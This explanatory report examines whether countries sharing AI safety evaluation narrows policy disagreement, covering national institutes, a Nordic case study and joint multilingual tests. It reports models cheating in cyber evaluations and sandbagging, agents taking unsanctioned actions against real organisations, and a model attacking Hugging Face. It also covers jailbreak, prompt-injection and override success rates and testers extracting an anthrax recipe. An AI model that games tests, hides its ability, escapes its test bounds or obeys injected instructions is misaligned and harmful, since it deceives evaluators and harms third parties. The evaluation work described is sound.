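# International sharing of AI safety evaluation expertise and its effect on national policy disagreement

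## What shared evaluation is and which disagreements it could settle

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. Governments use evaluations to judge whether a new model could, for example, help someone break into a company's computers or make a biological weapon. Most of this work concerns frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and most countries have few people who can test them. In those countries, a handful of experts supply most of the advice, and the government struggles to find independent reviewers for it.

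In pooled evaluation, several countries share staff, tools, tests or results. Supporters hope that this will produce a shared assessment, meaning agreement on what the evidence shows and how uncertain it is. They also hope that a shared assessment will narrow policy disagreement, meaning disputes within or between countries over what a government should do. A shared assessment does not guarantee that, because two governments can accept every number in the same test report and still pass opposite laws.

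### From a question to a score

An evaluator (the person or body that designs, runs or interprets an evaluation) first chooses a model and a question. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, is among the largest government evaluators. In October 2024 AISI said it had focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. The question has to be narrow enough to test, such as whether a model can break into a simulated company network without human help, rather than simply whether it is dangerous. AISI uses a simulated attack of 32 steps that would take a skilled human about 20 hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

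That exercise measures a capability, which is different from testing safeguards. The same newspaper watched four AISI experts test a chatbot's safeguards by asking it how to make anthrax. When it refused, they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe.

Evaluators also decide which tools the model may use and how much computing power it may spend on a task, and the amount of computing power affects the result. In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can understate what a model can do in a cyberattack and that the most informative tests may be expensive (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A country that can pay only for short runs may therefore conclude, in good faith, that a model is weaker than it is.

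A model's score can misrepresent its ability. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a completed task does not always demonstrate the skill it was meant to test. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which specialists call sandbagging. For both reasons, evaluators read the record of a model's actions as well as its score. Scores are subject to statistical noise too, and NIST, the US standards agency, argues in its guidance that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results.

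Interpreting the results is the hardest step. A model that finishes a simulated attack may fail against a well-defended network, and a capable model does harm only if somebody misuses it or it acts harmfully unprompted. Some evaluators try to close part of the gap between test results and real-world harm by measuring uplift, the difference between what people can do with and without a model. NIST's guidance on measuring uplift is still a draft, open for comment until February 2027.

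Evaluation takes more than skilled staff. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists computing power, access to the model, test data, tools for running and scoring tests, and the funding and agreements that keep these things available. Black-box access shows an evaluator only a model's inputs and outputs, while many rigorous audits require white-box access, which also covers its internal workings. Evaluators also want pre-deployment access, meaning permission to test a model before its public release. In Britain and the United States, this depends on voluntary agreements with developers. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has legal powers to demand access, according to the 2024 OECD.AI post *AI Safety Institutes*.

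Secure facilities matter because the tests themselves can go wrong. During a routine cyber evaluation at AISI in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI disclosed the incident and described changes to the security of its test environment that October.

### The national institutes

Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, announced AISI in November 2023. The United States, Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies. The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the current name follows a wider change of vocabulary. The federal government has adopted "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence",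 as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*. Most of the centre's published assessments carry the older abbreviation, CAISI, which remains more familiar.

The United States has the leading AI companies but a smaller institute than Britain. The US institute, CAISI, receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (July 2026) also counted a federal loan, which brought CAISI's total to about $15 million for the year, and put AISI's at almost six times that. Either comparison puts AISI at roughly $80–90 million a year. AISI has about 100 employees. Transformer reports that it has more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies about thirty people at CAISI if the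 two counts cover the same kinds of job.

The gap between AISI and CAISI may widen. HM Treasury promised AISI a further £120 million in October (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, a bill before Congress in July would have given CAISI $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thought the center needed closer to $100 million.

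The comparable figures for the smaller institutes are older. In 2024, CFG's *The global AI safety institute network, explained* listed 50 million Canadian dollars over five years for Canada, €46.5 million to set up the EU AI Office, and a 2022 grant of 50 million Singapore dollars for the centre that became Singapore's institute. CFG found no clear figure for Japan or France. These sums are a poor measure of testing capacity because the EU office also enforces a law and the Singaporean centre has a wider research remit.

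Pay explains part of the shortage of people. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) compared base salaries for technical staff:

| Employer | Annual base pay |
|---|---|
| EU AI Office, senior technical roles | $52,000–109,000 |
| AISI, senior technical roles | $126,000–175,000 |
| METR, a non-profit evaluator, technical roles | $200,000–340,000 |
| Leading AI companies' European offices, senior technical roles | $241,000–422,000, with some above $724,000 |

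The company figures do not include shares. A small country that wants its own institute has to hire from the same pool, which is the practical reason for borrowing expertise. Even a country as large as Japan plans to expand its institute partly through closer cooperation with foreign agencies and developers, according to Jiji Press' *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan*.

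A well-funded institute may still be unable to share what it learns. AISI keeps much of its research private. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that Trump administration officials told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its model assessments. A joint British-American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 still came out in July, but in November the Associated Press described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

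### Forms of sharing

In a joint test, two or more institutes examine the same model and compare or combine their results. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links national institutes, has also run joint exercises. Institutes can also exchange staff. The British-American agreement of April 2024 provided for transfers of experts, and such secondments can build lasting skills in a country that has few.

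Shared tools require fewer resources from the recipient. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, as open source in 2024. In June 2026 it added an Engineering Playbook that other organisations can use as a template for their own evaluation platforms. A shared tool makes results easier to compare, but any flaw in it affects everyone who uses it.

Reliance, in which a national authority uses another authority's assessment in making its own decision, requires the least capacity. AISI lists informing allied governments as one of its tasks. The receiving country doesn't have to run any tests, but it has to trust one that it may be unable to repeat. International panels are a step further from the testing, since their members review existing research and report on where it agrees. The best-known example in AI is the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

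A country can take part in a pooled evaluation without controlling it. Adan and colleagues separate authority over an evaluation's design (what to test, what counts as harm, how to score) from authority over its infrastructure (computing power, data, funding, model access). In the twelve African evaluation projects they studied, evaluators who controlled the design but not the infrastructure had at most partial independence. A country may therefore contribute tasks and translations to a joint test and still be unable to check the result, which affects whether sceptics at home will accept it.

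All these arrangements face several obstacles. *AI Safety Institutes* lists commercial and national-security secrecy, mismatched legal mandates, and unequal technical capacity. An institute that tested a model under a confidentiality agreement may have a clear answer but not be allowed to share it.

### Facts, forecasts, and values or interests

Two governments could disagree for several reasons over whether to restrict open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. AISI estimated in July 2026 that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed on cyber tasks about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

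Two governments may disagree about the facts. One may think that the models lag by two years, or that AISI's tasks are unrepresentative. More testing can address such disagreements directly, and a foreign evaluator can do the testing as well as a domestic one if both governments trust the work.

They may accept the measurement but disagree about whether the gap will keep narrowing, whether criminals will use the models, and whether defenders, who can download them too, will gain more. Repeated tests give forecasters a trend to work from, but the trend can change, and no test of a model measures how many people will misuse it.

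Governments may also agree on all of that and still want different things. A country whose firms depend on free models loses more from a restriction than a country whose firms sell closed ones. Some governments give more weight to a small chance of catastrophe, others to the freedom to do research. Evaluators are sometimes party to these disagreements. CAISI's mandate, in NIST's words, includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

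In practice, disputes about facts, values and interests overlap. The choice of which harms to test for already reflects values. A government with a commercial interest may also attack the data because that seems more respectable than stating the interest, so an apparent dispute about facts can continue regardless of the evidence. If a shared assessment settles the facts and the dispute continues, observers at least learn that it was about values or interests.

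### A simple decision rule

Suppose a government acts against a risk when the probability of harm multiplied by the loss exceeds the cost of acting, or *p* × *L* > *C*. This rule assumes the measure is fully effective. If the loss is 100 and the cost is 5, in the same unit, acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds 5%. Government A puts the probability at 2% and expects a loss of 2, so it waits, while Government B puts it at 20% and expects a loss of 20, so it acts.

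With a shared estimate of 10%, both governments have an expected loss of 10. This is more than the cost of acting, which is 5, so both act, and their policy disagreement came entirely from their different probability estimates. If acting instead costs Government A 15, perhaps because the measure would hurt an important industry, A still waits while B acts. The last row of the table shows a less obvious case.

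| Situation | Government A | Government B |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, equal costs | 2 < 5: waits | 20 > 5: acts |
| Shared estimate of 10%, equal costs | 10 > 5: acts | 10 > 5: acts |
| Shared estimate of 10%, A's cost is 15 | 10 < 15: waits | 10 > 5: acts |
| Separate estimates of 20% (A) and 8% (B), A's cost is 15 | 20 > 15: acts | 8 > 5: acts |

In the last row, the governments disagree about the risk but agree on policy. If they then agree that the risk is 10%, their situation matches the row above and their policies diverge, so a shared assessment can create a policy disagreement. It can also leave policies unchanged. With equal costs of 5, governments that put the risk at 6% and 40% both act, before and after they agree on an estimate.

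What the governments do also depends on which estimate they share. If acting costs 5, a shared estimate of 4% would lead both to wait. Agreement also doesn't make an estimate correct. If both rely on a single test that gives an estimate of 10% and the true figure is 3%, both pay 5 to avoid an expected loss of 3, and neither has a second estimate that might have revealed the error.

Two complications matter for small countries. First, a national measure against a model built abroad may prevent only part of the harm. If it prevents 30% of a harm of 100 that has a 10% probability, the expected benefit is 3, which is less than the cost of 5. A government that fully accepts the risk can then reasonably decline to act alone. Second, governments that agree the probability is between 2% and 20% may still disagree about whether to act, because a more cautious government plans for the upper end. How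 cautious to be is a question of values, so more testing can help only by narrowing the range.

### What would count as evidence of an effect

To show that a shared assessment brought people's views closer together, researchers need a record of those views from before and after it. The record should list risk estimates separately from policy preferences, since the arithmetic above shows that one can change without the other. Asking people afterward what they used to believe is a poor substitute, because people tend to remember their past views as matching their current ones.

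A before-and-after record still cannot show whether the assessment or the news changed someone's view. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. An official who read an evaluation that month and became more worried may have been reacting to the attack. It helps to compare recipients with similar experts or officials who saw the same news but not the assessment. Ideally, recipients would be chosen at random. Countries that volunteer for pooled evaluation probably had similar outlooks already, so simply comparing members with non-members would make the arrangement look more effective than it is.

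A policy change counts as an effect of an assessment only if it can be traced to that assessment. Good evidence would be a draft rule that officials changed after receiving a finding, with documents that give the finding as the reason. Timing alone can mislead. CAISI appears to have tested an Anthropic model days before the US government forced it offline in 2026, but Transformer's reporting suggests that the evaluations had little influence on the decision and that competing advisers to the president settled it.

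Few governments keep records good enough to meet all three conditions, so weaker evidence has to count for something, such as a citation in a ministry's reasoning or testimony from the officials involved. A joint statement shows that governments cooperated but is little evidence that anyone changed their mind. If positions don't move, that counts against shared evaluation only where the participants started far enough apart to converge and the assessment addressed the point on which they differed.

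## Nordic countries: few experts and divided views on AI risk

Nordic experts disagree widely about the risk from AI. In a November 2026 survey, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the region how likely AI was to cause "humanity's downfall". The newspaper defined this as advanced AI causing human extinction before 2050, or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. Omni's summary of the results, *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers, a technical university in Gothenburg, put the risk at 60–80%. Others called the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group declined to give a number because they thought far too little was known.

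The definition makes the answers hard to compare. It combines extinction with loss of control, though an expert could think the first unlikely and the second likely. It also covers only the period up to 2050, so someone who expects the same catastrophe in 2070 would look like an optimist.

Fifty people chosen by a newspaper are not a random sample of a profession. People with strong views may be more willing to answer, and three mathematicians at one university may have influenced each other. Those three answers would also distort an average. If the other 47 people had all answered 1%, the mean would be about 5%.

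*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports a larger survey, conducted in 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and checks whether some groups were more likely than others to take part. *Jeg er bekymret* (Braathen, 2026), an opinion piece by a Norwegian economics student, cites a more recent survey of 1,580 respondents, whose median estimate for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5% within 100 years and 10% with no time limit. The Chalmers answers are at least twelve times that 5%, for a period about a quarter as long. Svenska Dagbladet's survey is good evidence that Nordic opinion includes both extremes, but poor evidence of how many experts hold each view.

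Two Nordic researchers have publicly expressed different views of AI risk, though both knew that an OpenAI model had attacked Hugging Face. Fredrik Heintz, a computer scientist at Linköping University, spoke after OpenAI had disclosed the attack. He called the threat to humanity low but impossible to rule out, and expects AI to advance more slowly than it has until now, as Dagens PS's *Svensk professor om AI-risken* reported. Anders Sandberg of the Institute for Futures Studies cited the attack as a sign that alarm bells had been ringing for some time. In an essay summarised in Omni's *AI-forskaren*, he urged decision-makers not to wait for a catastrophe as proof, since by then it would probably be too late to intervene.

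Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers, told a symposium in Lund that AI had become the largest and most urgent question facing humanity (Häggström, 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*). (Omni did not name the three mathematicians in the survey.) In *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, he argued that the deepest disagreement may be between two views of what makes AI dangerous, rather than between optimists and critics, and suggested that this is why the debate is so hard to follow.

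### Strümke and Langsikt

The argument was more personal in Norway. Shortly before Easter 2026, the weekly Morgenbladet published a long feature on how afraid people should be of AI. Of the many specialists interviewed, two came to represent the opposing sides: Inga Strümke, a physicist who works on AI, and Aksel Braanen Sterri, a philosopher at the think tank Langsikt. A commentary in the technology news site Digi.no criticized the feature for casting Strümke as an academic ice queen who denies anything that can't be proven here and now, and Langsikt as doom-mongers in someone's pay.

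The tone worsened after publication. According to the commentary, opponents dismissed Sterri as "only" a philosopher and Strümke as "only" a physicist. The commentary's writer, a political scientist, thought both objections silly. Sterri and Strümke both had long educations and were active in the field. The writer also criticized the feature for treating language models, hostile superintelligence and great-power politics as one subject, which let each side pick the evidence that suited it.

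Strümke's own statements don't match the caricature. In July, *Inga Strümke* (Trong-Johansen, 2026) reported her view that AI agents were far better than most master's students. The article called her "Norway's AI expert", which suggests how small the field is. In October she accepted a prize from Akademikerne, a federation of graduate unions. In her speech, printed in Akademikerne's *Inga Strümke*, she said that the system in which the technology operates was the frightening thing, and that AI helps to concentrate power and capital. She warned against ever closer ties between technology companies and governments, and stressed the value of independent research. But she also thought it was probably only a matter of time before humans were no longer masters of the digital world they had built, and that there was little room for mistakes or for waiting to see. She gave the speech six months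 after the quarrel, so her views may have changed in between.

In *Innspill til ny nasjonal digitaliseringsstrategi* (2023), a submission to the Norwegian government, the think tank Langsikt (Senter for langsiktig politikk) argued that people understand the training process well but the resulting models poorly. It wrote that recent progress had come mainly from more data and computing power, with little new knowledge of how the models work. Langsikt also worries about AI's effect on power, and has drawn up ten "AI commandments" modelled on Norway's ten oil commandments of 1971. ANE's *Can we still shape the future of AI?* (2026) introduced them by suggesting that AI, like oil, could reshape power and labour markets in ways that are hard to reverse. Strümke would presumably agree with much of this.

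Sterri has gone further in an academic paper written with a co-author. *Automation and Its Discontents* proposes using social unrest over job losses to build political pressure for an enforced ban on risky AI development. Critics who regard Langsikt's risk assessments as advocacy can point to that paper.

They can also point to Langsikt's funding. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, reports that it recommended $660,000 over three years ($220,000 a year) for Langsikt's "advocacy work on AI safety policy in Norway" and $484,000 over two years ($242,000 a year) for its work on aid policy. The AI grant creates a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, since a donor that already considers advanced AI a serious risk is paying an organisation to argue for policies to reduce that risk, but it doesn't establish that the money changed anyone's conclusions.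 Funders usually pick groups that already agree with them, and the more likely effect is that one side gets heard more, which matters more in a country where few people work on the subject full-time.

### Which of these disagreements a test could settle

Outside tests could help most with claims about what current models can do, such as whether a model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon or can break out of a test environment. Heintz wants more of this testing, and told Swedish television that there was very little outside insight into the systems and too few third parties evaluating them. Langsikt's point about poorly understood models is only partly testable, because evaluators can find unexpected behaviour but can't prove that they have found all of it.

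Sharing evaluation findings might do little to narrow the gap between the percentages in Svenska Dagbladet's survey. Suppose an expert multiplies three probabilities: that systems able to overpower human institutions exist before 2050, that such systems act against people's wishes, and that nobody stops them. To use invented figures, an expert who puts each at 90% arrives at 73%, which is inside the Chalmers range, while a sceptic who says 50%, 10% and 10% arrives at 0.5%. If a series of evaluations persuaded the sceptic to raise the first probability to 90%, the sceptic's total would rise only to 0.9%, still 72 percentage points below the other expert's, even though the two would then agree about capability.

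Tests of behaviour bear on the second probability, though a sceptic can reply that how models behave in an artificial test is weak evidence about systems that don't exist yet. The third depends on governments, companies and luck. Researchers have run experiments on whether debate and evidence bring experts closer on such questions. For the respondents who refused to give a number, the dispute is partly about method. More test results might persuade some of them to give an estimate, but not those who think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an unprecedented event.

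Testing can't settle Strümke's worry about concentrated power, because a model's score doesn't show who owns the model or what they do with it. Economists and political scientists have better tools for studying that. Priorities are even harder to settle by testing. In the column *Kappløpet mot apokalypsen*, Kristjánsson (2026), a member of parliament for the left-wing party Rødt, told readers to forget the doomsday prophecies because AI is already doing harm. He could accept an evaluation that confirmed a future danger and still consider present harms more important. Nordic governments have also made different choices based on largely the same evidence, as they did over COVID-19 vaccines.

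A foreign evaluator might still help with the dispute over credentials and funding. British testers hold no positions in Norwegian academia, and Langsikt's donors don't fund them to argue a case in Norway. But they work for a government with commercial and security interests, so Norwegian sceptics would have to decide whether those interests troubled them less than those of the Norwegians in the dispute.

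### What the governments did

Politicians acted before the experts agreed. In August, Johansson (2026) argued in *OpenAI-modell var på rømmen. Nå må Norge våkne på KI-sikkerhet* that Norway was lagging behind the international discussion of AI safety. On 21 September, the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), an appeal to companies and governments.

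The Call says companies should accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, and give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It also says governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents, and ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Finally, it says UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

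For countries with few experts, the most relevant part of the Call is the phrase "trusted evaluation." The Call does not specify who would do the evaluating or whose trust would count. A test that satisfies a ministry might not satisfy Strümke or Sterri.

Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries had signed by the day of the launch, along with Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission. The countries were Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia, Latvia, Germany, the Netherlands, Ireland, Spain, Moldova, Türkiye, Kazakhstan, Bahrain, the United Arab Emirates, Kenya, South Africa, Singapore, Australia and Canada. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed. They include the countries with the most advanced developers and the one with the best-funded national institute. Sweden was the only Nordic country that had not signed. Its absence may be weak evidence of Swedish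 views on AI, since the country had held a general election eight days before the launch and the Call remained open to further signatures.

Leaders with widely different estimates of the risk could sign such a text. It is not binding and requires almost nothing of its signatories, so under the decision rule in the previous section, even a leader who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% could reasonably sign. These governments' positions on a mandatory testing law or an expensive national institute would show more about where they differ.

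At a meeting in Copenhagen on 6 November, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, announced that the safety of frontier models would be the country's top priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, and the ministry said it would follow up the Call (Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026)). The ministers also declared that the region relied too heavily on a few providers of critical digital services. The same concern could apply to evaluation if Nordic governments come to depend on one or two foreign institutes.

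Six days later, Micaelsen and the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026) in Oslo. They committed to "explore" cooperation between AISI and AI Norway, including shared testing and evaluation practices and an exchange of knowledge about the capabilities and risks of advanced systems. The statement creates no legal obligations, and the cooperation depends on available resources. Unlike the British-American agreement of 2024, it does not specifically provide for transfers of experts. It also covers defence technology and the commercial hosting of computing infrastructure.

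The two partners are badly matched. AISI tests frontier models. AI Norway (KI Norge), part of the Digitalisation Directorate, advises businesses and public bodies on using AI lawfully and safely, according to Head Topics' *KI Norge lanseres*. The Norwegian government has proposed adding an AI safety unit to AI Norway. Braathen welcomed this as a first step but wants a full institute. Until the unit has technical staff, Norway will have few people who can use what AISI teaches or notice if AISI is wrong.

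Nothing in the Call, the joint statement or the ministers' reported explanations suggests that a foreign evaluation changed anyone's mind. According to Anews, Støre said the Call was a response to concerns from representatives of AI companies. The Call mentions AI systems that had recently bypassed testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems, as well as warnings from scientists and executives. This evidence consists of incidents and testimony, and some of the testimony comes from people with a commercial stake.

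The timing also makes the British partnership an unlikely cause. Norway was already working on an AI safety strategy by 12 October, a month before the agreement with Britain, according to *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll* (Urke, 2026). The day after the signing, *Biovåpen og løpsk KI under lupen* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reported that the government was taking even the most extreme scenarios seriously, from biological weapons to technology that escapes control altogether. Norwegian officials may well have read AISI's published work before any of this, but none has publicly credited it with a change of position.

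The experts' views are no easier to trace. Svenska Dagbladet ran its survey after the summer's incidents, so the results can't show how those incidents affected the experts' views. The results could serve as a baseline if the newspaper surveyed the same 50 people again after British testing knowledge had reached Oslo, and compared the Norwegians' answers with the other Nordic experts' answers.

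## Joint tests by the network of national AI institutes, 2024–2026

National institutes have run three joint tests of AI models through the Network. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. Sweden, Finland and Denmark take part only through the EU. Norway, Iceland, China and India are not members, though China and India have their own institutes.

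The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 and first met in San Francisco that month. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain now coordinates its work, according to an announcement by DSIT, the British technology ministry. All three joint tests took place under the old name.

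The institutes ran the joint tests to learn how to test together, and none was meant to establish whether a particular model was safe. The most useful results concern how much competent evaluators can differ about the same model.

### The 2024 pilot

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on three public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). They knew that two were probably too easy for the best models, but this didn't matter for comparing methods, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

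The first benchmark consisted of school maths problems. All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples, but Singapore's score was 6.5 percentage points lower.

| Institute | Maths problems, % correct | Reading comprehension, F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 |
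| United Kingdom | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 |
| United States | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the difference to how the software extracted the final answer from the model's text and how much it let the model write. Working alone, Singapore would have had little reason to doubt its first figure, since 89.9% is a believable score.

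The gap in reading comprehension came instead from differences in how the teams prompted the model. The American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining its instructions. The other two teams gave basic instructions, and Singapore added four examples. The benchmark includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to test whether the model invents something, and its F1 score combines how much of the correct answer the model gives with how little it adds.

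The American and British scores differed by 9.4 points, more than 20 times either institute's stated margin of error, although neither had made a mistake. Those margins evidently did not account for the choice of instructions, so an official who saw only the British result would have thought it more precise than it was. The British method is closer to what an ordinary user would get from the model, and the American method is closer to what a determined user would get. For a dangerous capability, the result for a determined user is usually more relevant, because an attacker will make the effort.

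The American institute alone ran the third benchmark, a test of knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were in English for every language, which may have lowered the scores in other languages. The members discussed this and concluded that native speakers should help design such tests.

### Ten languages

The second exercise followed that advice. Singapore and Japan led a multilingual part, Britain led a cybersecurity part, and a summary appeared in February 2025. The institutes chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large from the French company Mistral and Google's Gemma 2. They started with 699 English prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (talking a model out of its rules). Members then produced more than 6,000 translated prompts in Cantonese, Farsi,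 French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, though they translated only part of the set into some languages.

Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Another language model marked each response as acceptable or unacceptable, and human reviewers at the institutes checked its verdicts. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own systems. Some of the expertise came from outside government. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), published by Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists five research groups that Australia drew on.

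Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that reviewers accepted, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japan's own analysis, attempts to make one model override its instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. Both models, however, protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages.

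The judge and the human reviewers disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, with the highest rates in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). In a typical disagreement, the response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information, and the judge accepted it because of the warning.

An overall disagreement rate can make a judge look better than it is. In one set of 400 Japanese responses, human reviewers rejected 81 as harmful, and the judge wrongly accepted 40 of those. These errors were only 10% of all the responses, but almost half of the harmful ones. The true share of harmful responses missed may be higher, because the reviewers could see the judge's verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree.

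Human reviewers also disagreed. The English and French reviewers read similar answers to a question about disabling copyright enforcement, but only the French reviewer thought the answer was detailed enough to act on. When a model repeated a secret password, apparently by accident, the Chinese reviewer counted the attack as successful and the English reviewer counted it as failed. Vij and colleagues attributed more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote, so reviewers' judgement could account for up to a fifth.

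Some of these differences had more to do with law and values than with measurement. One prompt asked about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's Cantonese reviewer pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so the request was harmless there. The same reviewer had to accept a response that explained how to make a fake video of a public figure, because the scoring guide allowed it if the model added a warning. The reviewer objected to the rule but followed it, so the response counts as agreement in the totals.

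Specialists were scarce even in this large exercise. One native speaker checked all the Telugu responses, and one evaluator checked the Farsi ones. Translation also caused problems. In a prompt about handwriting, the English word "forge" became the Malay word for "copy", which made the request sound more innocent.

In the cybersecurity part, Britain tested Mistral Large on the public benchmark Cybench and on one that France had developed internally. Japan and South Korea translated the material. This time the institutes agreed on the model's instructions beforehand, which saved them from having to reconcile results afterwards, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

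### AI agents

By July 2025 the institutes had moved on to testing agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which were run in nine languages, and Britain again led the cybersecurity tests.

Singapore's part used 156 tasks per language, with simulated tools to prevent harm outside the test. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group contained vague requests that an agent could handle unsafely, such as a request to send private information to a contact whose name matched two people. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the mobile payment service M-Pesa. Singapore's Hindi translators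 replaced it with an Indian equivalent.

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* that the larger of two unnamed models passed 46% of the tasks on average and the smaller one 23%. These figures are less alarming than they look beside those from the second exercise, because agents failed not only for behaving dangerously but also for refusing innocent requests or being unable to work their tools. In English, about 30% of the innocent tasks failed during execution. France's institute argued that a single pass rate is extremely difficult to interpret, because passing means refusing some tasks and completing others.

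Agents were harder to hijack with hidden instructions in Farsi than in English. Canadian analysts concluded that this was because the models were worse at following instructions in Farsi, not because they were safer. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improves.

Two automated judges scored the agents this time, and they disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% and 28% of cases on average. In most risk categories they were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's reviewers disagreed with them on 38% and 42% of the Kiswahili tasks. Often an agent began a harmful task, then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers marked this as a failure because the agent had partly complied, but a judge might pass it because the harm was incomplete. The judges were generally more lenient than the human reviewers, though stricter in Mandarin.

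The human reviewers had trouble agreeing on what was harmful. They debated, for example, whether an agent may send a patient's data to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Some forced every case into pass or fail, while others often chose "not applicable". Perhaps for that reason, the larger model's pass rate in English differs between the national chapters, at 57% in Canada's and about 60% in France's and South Korea's.

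For the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking exercises under varied settings. Doubling the text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (words or parts of words), produced almost no extra successes. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this might not hold for more capable models. A year later the British institute warned that low-budget tests could understate what models can do, so joint findings can go out of date quickly.

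Technical faults in the tests, such as missing files, appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of the ten attempts failed because of this error.

The published report on the exercise, in which nine institutes took part, also contradicts itself about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. In the statistical analysis, "Model E" did worse at high temperatures and "Model F" was largely unaffected, but the list of key findings reverses the two. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* repeated the reversed version.

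### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues coded each member's role in each exercise to see how the institutes divided the work. This gave 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the third exercise. Seven are blank because the pilot's report lists only the three institutes that led it.

They distinguish authority over a test's design from authority over its infrastructure. Design authority can be divided further into framework authority and content authority. An institute with framework authority decides what counts as harm and how to score it, while one with content authority supplies tasks, data or languages within rules that others have set.

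| Institutes | Exercises led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it led or added new test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, United Kingdom | all three | all three | all three |
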